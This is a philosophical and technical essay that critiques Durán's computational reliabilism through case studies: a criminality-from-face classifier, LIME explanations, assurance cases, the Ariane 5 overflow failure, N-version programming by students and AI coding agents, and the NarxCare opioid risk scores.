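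Calling Bullshit also objects to using convictions as a measure of criminality. Juries seem to convict unattractive defendants more readily than attractive ones. If Chinese judges have a similar bias, a program could learn which facial features make conviction more likely without learning anything about who commits crimes.

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, tested how easily a difference between photo collections can be mistaken for a difference between people. They took 1,721 mugshots from a NIST collection and as many photos from an ordinary face collection. They trained a simple classifier on 60 percent of the photos, and it sorted the rest with 95.86 percent accuracy. Then they gave it 689 photos from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction. It classified 63 percent of the people in these photos as criminals.

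The classifier had evidently learned what the mugshot collection looked like. That does not prove that Wu and Zhang's network did the same, since they used ID photos instead of mugshots and processed them more carefully, but their tests do not rule it out.

Bowyer and colleagues also doubt that there is anything for such a program to detect. They imagine photos of one person taken before he thinks of a crime, after he decides on it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. A developer would have to choose which photos to label "criminal", and any choice implies either that the person was born with a criminal's face or that the decision, the crime or the conviction changed it.

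In their reply, Wu and Zhang called it a "serious oversight" to have treated convictions as the truth about who is a criminal. They admitted that they could not control for social and economic status, and guessed that doing so would have lowered their accuracy. They insisted that they had controlled for smiles, though not for fainter differences such as a relaxed or strained expression. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw the non-criminal faces as relaxed, not smiling. That hardly helps their case, because being relaxed in front of a camera is not part of the structure of a face either.

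### Whether the errors were rare

Wu and Zhang opposed any practical use of their program, and they tried to calm fears about it with a calculation. They assumed that it flags 89 percent of criminals and 7 percent of other men, and that 0.36 percent of people in China are criminals. The probability that a flagged man is a criminal is then

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 0.0439,

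or about 4.4 percent. So about 96 of every 100 men it flagged would not be criminals, even if it worked as well on the public as it did in the study.

False accusations at that rate are far too common to be SIS-Errors, however grave each one is. Measuring the program's ordinary success rate on the right people would have been enough to reject it. Durán can still use the example, since he allows in a footnote that his conditions may also deal with ordinary errors. The example illustrates an incorrect indicator well, but not the problem Humphreys raised.

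### The anti-defeat clause

As Durán words it, the clause lets a person, S, keep an indicator unless another one is *epistemically available* to her that would lead her to stop believing the output if she used it. The other indicator is a *defeater*, and S may have to adopt it in place of the old one.

The original indicator here was the program's high accuracy on test photos from the same sources as its training photos. Durán's defeater is the requirement that the criteria for calling someone a criminal exclude facial traits and draw on social, psychological or economic theories of crime. Anyone who accepted this requirement would stop believing the program's outputs.

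But nobody could use the requirement as a new ground for trusting this program, although Durán describes it as the algorithm's new indicator. A program that receives only faces has no information left to use once its developers exclude facial traits. So in this case the clause leads people to revoke their judgement that the algorithm is reliable, as Humphreys recommends, but for a better reason than a single error.

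Durán's wording also seems to require a defeater to provide a rival indicator, which is more than a defeater needs to do. The critics had no better way of recognising criminals. They only gave reasons to think that the program's accuracy on these photos was no evidence that it could recognise criminals. Philosophers call such reasons *undercutting* defeaters, because they remove the support for a conclusion without showing that it is false.

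He could repair the clause by counting a better test as the rival indicator. Bowyer and colleagues suggest testing on photos of identical twins when only one twin has a criminal record, or of similar-looking people cropped from the same group photo. If accuracy fell to chance on such pairs, S would have to give up her belief, and she wouldn't need a theory of crime to know that.

### Misleading defeaters and the threat of a regress

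The clause belongs to the *defeasibility* theories of knowledge, which philosophers developed in the 1960s after Edmund Gettier showed that a justified belief can be true by luck. In *Knowledge: Undefeated Justified True Belief* (1969), Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed that knowledge based on evidence is justified true belief whose justification no further truth defeats. In the simplest version, a truth defeats your justification if adding it to your evidence would leave your belief unjustified.

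Lehrer and Paxson saw that this version rules out too much. Suppose you see Tom Grabit, whom you know, steal a library book. Unknown to you, his mother has said that Tom was far away and that his identical twin was in the library. Learning this would give you a reason to doubt what you saw. But his mother is a pathological liar and the twin does not exist. It seems absurd that a lie you never heard could stop you from knowing who took the book. Philosophers call the truth that she said this a *misleading defeater*. Lehrer and Paxson proposed, roughly, that a truth defeats your justification only if you were justified in believing it to be false. You had no such belief about what Tom's mother said, so the fact that she said it does not defeat your justification.

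Durán's clause counts only available defeaters, so it excludes lies that S could not have heard. But available defeaters can also be misleading. Suppose an auditor wrongly but credibly reports that the developers of a sound face-matching program tested it on its own training photos. A border agency that reads the report should probably stop relying on the test results until someone has checked the claim. This is a sensible outcome for a theory of justification, but it means that people who follow the clause can temporarily lose the use of a good algorithm.

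Durán also adds a defeater-defeater clause, which requires that no further indicator undermine the new one. He thinks this helps to prevent an infinite regress. By itself, however, it only moves the question to the further indicator, which something else might undermine. The regress stops because only a finite number of challenges are available to anyone at a given time. S can start from the challenges that nobody has answered and work backwards. The dispute over Wu and Zhang's study contains a chain of this kind:

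- High accuracy is a reason to trust the program.
- The accuracy may come from differences between the sources of the photos.
- Wu and Zhang added noise to the photos to hide traces of the cameras, and the network still classified about 77 percent correctly.
- Noise that hides traces of a camera does not hide a man's expression.

Nobody seems to have answered the last point, so the noise test fails as a general reply to the worry about sources, and the accuracy figure doesn't support trust. This procedure doesn't produce a result if the challenges run in a circle, but it handles most practical disputes.

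### Who has to look for defeaters

Durán does not define "epistemically available", and whether the clause can prevent errors depends on what the term means. If it covers only what people already have in mind, a police force can keep trusting a bad program as long as it reads nothing about it. If it covers everything published, hardly anyone could tell whether their trust is justified. A reasonable compromise is to include whatever a person would find in a search suited to their role and to the harm a mistake could do.

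Wu and Zhang fell short of that standard from the start, because they had collected the photos themselves and knew that photos with different labels came from different sources. They had also cited the psychologist Alexander Todorov's research on first impressions of faces. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, Todorov studies what people think when they see a face, not whether they are right. He became a critic of work like Wu and Zhang's, co-writing *Physiognomy's New Clothes* with Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell. Outsiders also found reasons for doubt in the month the study appeared, when The Intercept's *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals* (2016) compared it to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the skull.

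Even when everyone can find a defeater, they may not treat it as decisive. In 2020, two other researchers, Hashemi and Hall, reported 97 percent accuracy at the same task in a peer-reviewed journal. All their criminal photos came from a mugshot collection and all the others from elsewhere. Hashemi and Hall mentioned this difference but thought it might have helped the classifier only slightly. Neither they nor the reviewers treated it as a decisive defeater. One of the two researchers later told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed to a retraction.

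Bowyer and colleagues propose that reviewers should reject any study of this type in which the data for each label come entirely from a different source. A reviewer can apply this rule without understanding the algorithm, but a police force that sees only an accuracy figure cannot, and neither can a certifier without information about the design. Durán also applies the clause to the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, where finding the defeater would have helped only before the launch.

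### Huskies, wolves and what transparency can do

People can also look for defeaters inside the algorithm. Durán argues that transparency does not justify belief in an output, and uses Wu and Zhang as an example. In his view, they argue in a circle, defending the network's outputs by citing the functions that produced them. But developers calculate an AUC by comparing outputs with labels, which requires no knowledge of the network's inner functions. The AUC is a technical indicator of the kind Durán recommends. His example therefore counts against relying on accuracy alone and has little bearing on transparency.

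The husky and wolf classifier is a better test of his claim. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin built it for *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), which introduced LIME. They deliberately trained it on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested that it might be using snow. After the students saw which parts of the images LIME highlighted as the basis for the predictions, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

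The explanations gave the students an undercutting defeater, and would have even if all ten predictions had been correct. Such defeaters help guard against rare grave errors, because the success rate may give no sign of trouble before the first one. This doesn't mean that transparency justifies belief in an output. If LIME had highlighted fur and ears, the students would still have needed evidence that the classifier could tell the animals apart by those features. Durán seems right that an explanation can't replace evidence of reliability, but he gives too little weight to its power to defeat such evidence. He comes close to admitting this in a footnote, where he allows that an explanation might show that Wu and Zhang's network ignored everything scientifically relevant.

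In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) describes recent uses of Durán's theory as attempts to respond to opacity or circumvent it, and so to justify beliefs about the reliability of computational processes. If computational reliabilists want to circumvent opacity, they have to do without the discovery about the snow, which would be a mistake. If they respond to opacity by collecting every kind of evidence about an algorithm, they can include explanations. But then their theory is no longer a complete alternative to transparency, because some of its best defeaters come from looking inside the algorithm.

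*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) combines the two approaches by using computational reliabilism to defend explanation methods such as LIME. On this view, researchers may rely on an explanation that only approximates what the model does if they have validated the method that produced it. Oh gives them good reason to be careful, citing research in which many popular methods gave unstable explanations and a proof that some widely used ones can do no better than guessing at how a neural network behaves.

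An explanation that reveals nothing wrong is weak evidence that a classifier is sound, just as one clean rerun is weak evidence that a computation has no intermittent fault. An explanation showing that the classifier relied on snow in a photo of a husky is easier to check, because someone can paste the husky onto grass and see whether the answer changes.

Explanations also have to reach someone who can interpret them. Wu and Zhang published the features that separated their two groups and interpreted them as a discovery about criminals. Calling Bullshit recognised the effects of a smile in the same features. The case study emphasises that critics did not need to examine the algorithm's details, but their best argument started from this list of features.

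### Assurance cases

Engineers have a practice that makes searching for defeaters part of somebody's job. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a particular use. In *eliminative argumentation*, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, developers gain confidence by listing reasons the argument might fail and eliminating them one at a time. They ask whether a claim could be false, whether the evidence could be faulty, and whether the claim could be false even if the evidence is sound.

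*Assurance 2.0*, an approach by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, borrows its standard from defeasibility theories of knowledge. The argument should be *indefeasible*, which means that its authors are confident that no doubt they have overlooked or left open would change the decision. They also record the defeaters they considered and how they answered them, so that later reviewers can check the reasoning. A record for Wu and Zhang's study might have looked like this:

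| Possible defeater | Evidence or reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The network memorised its training photos | Accuracy fell to 48 percent with random labels | Answered |
| It recognised traces of different cameras | Accuracy was still about 77 percent with added noise | Partly answered |
| It recognised relaxed expressions | Wu and Zhang did not control for them | Open |
| It recognised signs of social status | Wu and Zhang expected lower accuracy if they controlled for it | Open |
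| "Criminal" meant wanted or convicted, not guilty | Wu and Zhang conceded the point about convictions | Open |

With three entries open, nobody following the method could have claimed that the program recognises criminals. An assurance case can therefore prevent misplaced trust as well as diagnose it afterwards. This works only if someone thinks of the right defeaters, and the people writing the case cannot prove that their list is complete.

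Engineers have used eliminative argumentation on large systems, including the one that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own particle beams. Evidence that assurance cases make systems safer comes mostly from case histories, and some of those are discouraging. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case (an assurance case about safety). Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that the people responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to support that conclusion.

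In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a frontier AI model lacks the ability to give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put a number on their confidence in the conclusion, though trying to do so could improve the argument. They also proposed a way for developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Such an argument needs regular review because a better way to draw out the model's abilities may be a new defeater.

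## The loss of Ariane 5 and failures that cannot be rerun

On 4 June 1996, Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. Durán uses the loss to illustrate SIS-Errors. It is a hard case for his conditions because nobody could fly the rocket again to see whether the error recurred.

### What happened in the first 40 seconds

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer used these measurements to steer by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, and the main computer was meant to switch to the backup if the active one failed.

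The software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. One part aligned the unit before launch and produced nothing meaningful after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

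The alignment program calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted this number from a 64-bit floating-point format, which has an enormous range, to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. Suppose the bias had peaked at 8,000 on Ariane 4, about a quarter of the maximum, and that it rose in proportion to velocity. On Ariane 5 it would have reached 40,000, which is 7,233 above the maximum. Some programs would silently turn 40,000 into 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536. The program on Ariane 5 instead detected the problem and raised an *exception*, a signal that an instruction has failed.

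The specification required each inertial reference unit to respond to any exception by reporting a failure, saving the details and shutting down its processor. The backup unit did so 36.7 seconds after the main engine ignited, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore its boosters away, which triggered its self-destruct system.

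The misrepresentation, in Humphreys' sense, occurred when the main computer interpreted a diagnostic pattern as the rocket's orientation. The overflow was not a misrepresentation, because the conversion produced no number. Engineers could have prevented the loss after the overflow too. The Inquiry Board noted that both units were still healthy when they shut down and could have kept sending their best estimates.

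### Why the variable had no protection

The engineers had looked for this type of error. They analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk of an overflow, including the horizontal bias. They protected only four, to keep the load on the unit's computer below 80 percent. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

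The engineers left three variables unprotected and were wrong about one of them, the horizontal bias. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the decision. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference unit. The engineers did not explain in the source code why the three variables had no protection, so outside reviewers had little chance to question the decision.

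Durán's statement that the system had worked properly on Ariane 4 and in "all testing on Ariane 5" is true only in the sense that no test had revealed the fault. According to the Inquiry Board, nobody tested the unit with Ariane 5's countdown, flight times and trajectory. Full-flight simulations used software models instead of the real units. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped this in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. A ground test with simulated signals for the new trajectory would have exposed the fault.

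Durán also calls the loss statistically insignificant, but that depends on what we count, as it did with false matches in face recognition. The unit worked in one-millisecond cycles, so its failure was extremely rare per cycle. Counted by flight, 50 successes on Ariane 4 followed by this loss would give a failure rate of about 2 percent, which is not negligible. For Ariane 5 alone, the failure rate was one out of one. The same software would presumably have failed on every flight with that trajectory, so the error was rare only because nobody had flown the trajectory before.

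### A flight that nobody could repeat

An anonymous reviewer of Durán's paper used Ariane 5 to challenge the anti-bad-luck condition, which treats a repeated error as evidence of a systematic fault. The reviewer pointed out that rerunning an algorithm under similar conditions is not always possible or rational. Even if the error had been random, it would seem wrong to dismiss the loss of a rocket as bad luck.

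Durán accepted the point and replied that such cases involve an incorrect indicator, so the anti-defeat clause applies. As the defeater, he suggests an indicator that accounts for a unit capable of handling 64-bit floating-point numbers. But the unit already handled such numbers, and the overflow occurred when it converted one to a 16-bit integer. A better candidate for the defeater is a comparison of the horizontal bias with the new trajectory. A larger integer format would have prevented the overflow, but engineers would have had no reason to demand one until they made that comparison.

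Durán may also have conceded too much, because engineers could repeat the computation even though they could not repeat the flight. They recovered both units near the launch site, read out their memories, and ran the software with the trajectory recorded during the flight. The simulations reproduced the failure of both units. The anti-bad-luck condition therefore works here as a diagnosis, because enough of the inputs survived. It did not prevent the failure, although engineers could have run much the same simulation before launch with the predicted trajectory.

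### One failure that fits three conditions

Durán's scheme matches each way an indicator can fail with its own condition, but Ariane 5 fits all three.

| Type of failed indicator | How it fits Ariane 5 | What its condition would have required before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | The software's record was good evidence only for trajectories like Ariane 4's | Suspend trust until someone shows that the unit works on the new trajectory |
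| Incorrect | Engineers relied on a margin of safety that did not exist | Give up that reason once trajectory data undermine it |
| Missing | Nobody tested the unit with the new trajectory | Have the relevant community debate and check the unit |

The cause of the error is just as hard to classify. Durán classifies the overflow as a program fault, but he also says it arose because engineers reused the software without adequately checking it against Ariane 5's different flight dynamics. That sounds more like a change in the environment.

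The ambiguity matters little for prevention, because each condition could have led engineers to run the same simulation. But people were more likely to follow some conditions than others. Reviewers at every level, including outside experts, had already dealt with thousands of potential problems and missed this one. More scrutiny might not have helped unless someone had asked about the trajectory. A search for defeaters might also have failed, because the partners had agreed to leave the decisive data out of the requirements.

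Conditional reliability would have been the easiest to apply, because everyone knew that the software was moving to a new rocket. The Inquiry Board proposed something very similar, that every mission-critical device should come with a statement of its operating limits. With such a statement, engineers could have seen that the unit did not suit Ariane 5's trajectory.

The classification matters more after the loss, because it affects what people should believe about Ariane 4. The horizontal bias could not reach the limit on that rocket's trajectory, so its engineers could reasonably go on trusting the software. Conditional reliability allows this, but if the software's record was an incorrect indicator, that record never gave good grounds for trust, even on Ariane 4.

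Durán could reply that the inference from success on Ariane 4 to success on Ariane 5 was never a good one, and so was an incorrect indicator. By that reasoning, every inadequate indicator becomes incorrect once we include the new context in its description. For example, accuracy on bare faces was never a good reason to trust software on masked ones. Whether an indicator counts as inadequate or incorrect therefore depends on how we word it, much as the reliability of a process depends on how broadly we describe it.

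### What "independent" means for a backup

The backup unit was in effect a rerun during the flight, with the same program and nearly the same inputs but separate hardware. It produced the same failure, which is strong evidence of a systematic fault. Suppose that a unit breaks down at random once in 10,000 hours, or 36 million seconds. The chance that the second unit breaks down by accident within 0.072 seconds of the first, the length of one data cycle, is

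0.072 / 36,000,000 = 0.000000002,

or two in a billion.

However, the backup could not protect the rocket against this fault. Engineers can use independent runs of the same program to diagnose a systematic fault, but a system can survive one only if its backup does not share the fault, which usually requires different software.

A *common-cause failure* occurs when several parts fail for the same reason. Suppose that each of two units fails in a share p of missions, and that a share c of these failures have a cause that also disables the other unit. The probability that both fail is about

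c × p + ((1 − c) × p)².

If p is one in 1,000 and c is zero, both fail in one mission in a million. If c is only 10 percent, both fail in about one mission in 10,000, a hundred times as often. For the overflow on Ariane 5, c was effectively 100 percent.

The Inquiry Board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. When a part wears out, it makes sense to switch it off and use an identical backup. The designers applied the same rule to software because they considered software correct until it was shown to be at fault. The Board recommended assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

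### The Knight and Leveson experiment

One remedy is *N-version programming*. Separate teams write N different programs for the same task, and the system runs them all at once and compares their outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control parts of its wings and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Swedish railways ran two programs for signalling and turned the lights red when the results differed. A rocket in flight cannot safely stop when its programs disagree, so it would need at least three programs and a majority vote.

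The calculated benefit of voting is largest if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified missile defence system should launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

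Individually, six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of inputs. But their failures overlapped far more often than they would have if the programs had failed independently. Two programs that fail independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂ should both fail on about 1,000,000 × p₁ × p₂ of the million inputs. One program failed 2,297 times and another, from the other university, failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, when independence would predict about two.

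Two or more of the programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently.

Programmers working separately made similar mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Programs with different mistakes could also fail on the same difficult inputs.

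Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment's task was too small, its testing inadequate and its programming process too casual. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. They also argued that the critics' long specifications had dictated so much of the design that the programs could hardly differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later examined programs written by a process close to the critics' own and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

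The reply is convincing about independence. The critics have a better point about size. The programs had at most about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other applications. They also never claimed that voting was useless. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a group of three failed on about 40. The failure counts imply that a group would have failed on only about one in a million if the programs had failed independently.

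### Programs written by AI models

Different AI models can now write many versions of a program cheaply, but the models may share training data and tendencies. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test programs largely on their own. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests.

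| Result on a million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | About 127 | About 115 |
| Average failures of one program | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | About 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often on average than the students', but voting helped the agents less. Voting reduced the average number of failures by a factor of about three for the agents and about 17 for the students. This comparison depends heavily on a few bad programs, so it does not show that AI models generally make more similar mistakes than people.

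Most of the agents' failures came from one geometric mistake. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest circle has a radius of 2, but the one through all three has a radius of 4.25. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 3. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents, so a majority vote could easily give the wrong answer.

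Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern on 224 programming problems. They compared programs from twelve language models, and about 66 percent of the pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure rose to about 72 percent. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes voting will catch rare errors, since such errors are likely to appear on unusual inputs.

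Combining five programs by vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which is 44 percent of the improvement that would have been possible if their errors were independent. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible improvement. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so rewording the question for one model is a poor substitute for using different models. These results are for programs written by models and may not hold for other kinds of output.

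Independence is also very hard to establish where it would matter most. Knight and Leveson cite a standard that allows airliners at most one critical failure in a billion hours. Two programs that each failed once in 32,000 hours would meet it if their failures were independent. But a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm this by running the pair. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

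### What a proof would have covered

Durán writes that formal verification would have detected the error on Ariane 5. In *formal verification*, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input it allows. The proof therefore covers cases that nobody has tested, and it also applies to the backup unit, which runs the same program.

To rule out the overflow, engineers would have had to prove that the horizontal bias always stays between −32,768 and 32,767. If the bias equals k × v, where v is the horizontal velocity and k is a positive constant, then v must never exceed 32,767 / k. The proof therefore needs a maximum for v, which has to come from the specification. The proof would have succeeded with Ariane 4's trajectory but failed with Ariane 5's, revealing the fault. It would also have failed without a maximum, but engineers would have learned nothing new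 from that because they already knew the variable was at risk.

Durán's claim is too strong, because the specification did not include the new trajectory. Verification might still have helped, since the engineers would have had to write down the maximum velocity they were assuming, and someone could then have compared it with Ariane 5's flight plan. The Inquiry Board recommended similar steps without mentioning formal proof. It said that engineers should identify every assumption in the code about the values it would receive, check the range of each variable, and include trajectory data in specifications and tests.

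The specification required Ariane 5's inertial reference unit to shut down after any exception, so engineers could have proved that the unit met its specification and still lost the rocket. They could have proved that the main computer never treats diagnostic data as flight data, but only if someone had thought to require it. A proof about a program also assumes that the hardware works, and a faulty processor like Facebook's core 59 could get the arithmetic wrong even if the program were correct.

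Even if the engineers had found the overflow, they would have had to decide what the program should do when the number was too large. Capping the horizontal bias at 32,767 would have been harmless, because the alignment program served no purpose after lift-off. But if the program had capped a velocity that the main computer used for steering, the rocket could have gone off course without raising any exception.

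## The NarxCare opioid score and errors nobody had thought to check for

Durán proposed strengthened social scrutiny for errors that nobody has considered, unlike the Ariane 5 overflow, which the engineers had considered but wrongly ruled out. His example is NarxCare, software that scores how risky it may be to prescribe opioids and other controlled drugs to a patient.

### What NarxCare computes

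American states keep databases, called prescription drug monitoring programmes, of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. NarxCare, a product of the company Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss), turns a patient's records in these databases into scores. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of the 54 American programmes have adopted it. According to a paper quoted by Drug War Facts, doctors and pharmacists can see the scores in a patient's electronic record, sometimes beside height, weight and allergies.

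Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) explains the calculation. Each patient gets separate Narx Scores for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, each from 000 to 999. For the opioid score, the program counts prescribers, pharmacies, doses of opioids and sedatives, and days on which prescriptions overlap, in each of four periods of up to two years. It converts each count to a number from 0 to 99 that shows roughly where the patient ranks in the state's database, and takes a weighted average.

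The manual's sample patient averages 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlaps. The weights are 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2, which gives

(77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) / 8 = 63.

The last digit is the number of active opioid prescriptions, so with two of them the patient scores 632. Only about 1 percent of patients score 600 or more.

A separate Overdose Risk Score indicates how likely the patient is to die of an accidental overdose. It comes from a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, with nine inputs from the same database. The total opioid dose over the past year has the largest weight. Bamboo Health warns repeatedly that nobody should provide or refuse a drug because of NarxCare alone.

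### Kathryn and her dogs

In July 2020, a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan went to hospital in severe pain from endometriosis. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021), by Maia Szalavitz, calls her Kathryn, her middle name. Doctors admitted her and gave her intravenous opioids. On the fourth day, a staff member told her that the scores in her chart were high and that she needed help "that is not pain-related". The hospital stopped the opioids and discharged her while she was still in pain. About two weeks later, her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report.

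Kathryn's only other doctor was a psychiatrist who treated her for post-traumatic stress disorder. She did take a benzodiazepine, a sedative that raises the risk of overdose when combined with opioids. But she eventually found another possible explanation for her scores in her two dogs' prescriptions, which pharmacies record under the owner's name. The dogs took opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates. Dogs can need large doses of benzodiazepines, so Kathryn's record apparently showed a woman getting high doses of several drugs from many prescribers.

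Under the formula, prescriptions for a dog could greatly raise its owner's score. Suppose an owner's own prescriptions give her 30 for prescribers, 30 for pharmacies, 40 for each type of dose and 30 for overlaps, for an average of 35. If the vets' prescriptions for her dogs raise these numbers to 70, 60, 60, 90 and 60, the average becomes 65. With two active opioid prescriptions for herself and two for her dogs, her score rises from 352 to 654, which puts her in roughly the top 1 percent.

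Such a score accurately summarizes the entries under Kathryn's name but misdescribes the drugs she takes. Her doctors evidently read it as a description of her, and on that reading it was a misrepresentation in Humphreys' sense. Nobody seems to have confirmed that the dogs caused her high scores, though, and the company told WIRED, without giving a figure, that pets "very rarely" have this effect.

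Durán says that NarxCare was surely reliable for everyone except Kathryn, but the reporting he relies on gives reasons to doubt this. WIRED cites a study in which 20 percent of the patients most likely to be flagged as "doctor shoppers", people who visit many doctors to collect drugs, had cancer. Ryan Ward, a recovery advocate in Florida, had trouble filling prescriptions for buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction and greatly lowers the risk of death. A pharmacist found that he had an extremely high overdose score. Buprenorphine is itself an opioid, so taking it can raise the score. An error that affects only pet owners may be rare, but misleadingly high scores in general probably are not.

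### How well the scores predict harm

Bamboo Health reports two tests of the original overdose score. The table adds Hooker and colleagues' evaluation of a similar score from Epic, an electronic health records company. Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* quotes a researcher who was alarmed that this was the first real test of Epic's model.

| Score and period | People tested | Outcome used as the standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
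|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarxCare, first state, 2013–2016 | Over 5,000 who died and 500,000 others | Accidental overdose death, confirmed by autopsy | 57 percent | 81 percent |
| NarxCare, second state, 2017–2023 | About 400 who died and 32,000 others | Accidental overdose death | 63 percent | 41 percent |
| Epic, 2021–2022 | About 705,000 primary care patients | Opioid use disorder or overdose within a year | 8 percent | 99.6 percent |

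*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the outcome whom the score flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag. In the second state, NarxCare flagged 63 percent of patients who died and 59 percent of those who did not. Flagging 60 percent of patients at random would have done almost as well. High scores were more informative, because the odds of dying were about 4.4 times as high for patients scoring 500 or more as for those scoring below 200.

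Bamboo Health points out that by then illegal opioids, which do not appear in the databases, caused many more of the deaths, and that more patients were taking medicines for addiction. The company has since developed a second version of the score, which it says did better in tests.

The company also states that 75 percent of flagged patients in the first state, and 52 percent in the second, were true positives. These figures follow from the sensitivity and specificity only if half of all patients die of an overdose. The first data set had about a hundred other patients for every death. At that ratio, only about 3 percent of flagged patients would be true positives.

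Independent evidence is limited. *Validation and Threshold Identification of a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program* (Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 2021) compared the opioid Narx Score with a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use. Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* quotes its conclusion that NarxCare is an effective "initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener". A screener picks out people for a closer look, so even this favourable result does not support refusing anyone treatment.

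The economist Angela Kilby built an imitation of the overdose model from the insurance records of about 7 million people. WIRED reports that when she flagged the people with the top 1 percent of scores, only 11 percent of them had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. Her model used different data from NarxCare's, so the figure is only a rough guide to how NarxCare performs.

In *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) found three public studies of the overdose score, all on small groups of patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive, about as good as simple lists of warning signs. Nobody had tested whether using it helped or harmed patients, or whether it worked equally well for different groups.

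By contrast, the developers of STORM, a similar tool at the Veterans Health Administration, tested it on more than 1.1 million patients, and researchers ran randomised evaluations of its effect on health. They also checked whether it predicted equally well for different groups and found that it did less well for older, non-white and female veterans, so people could start to correct that weakness.

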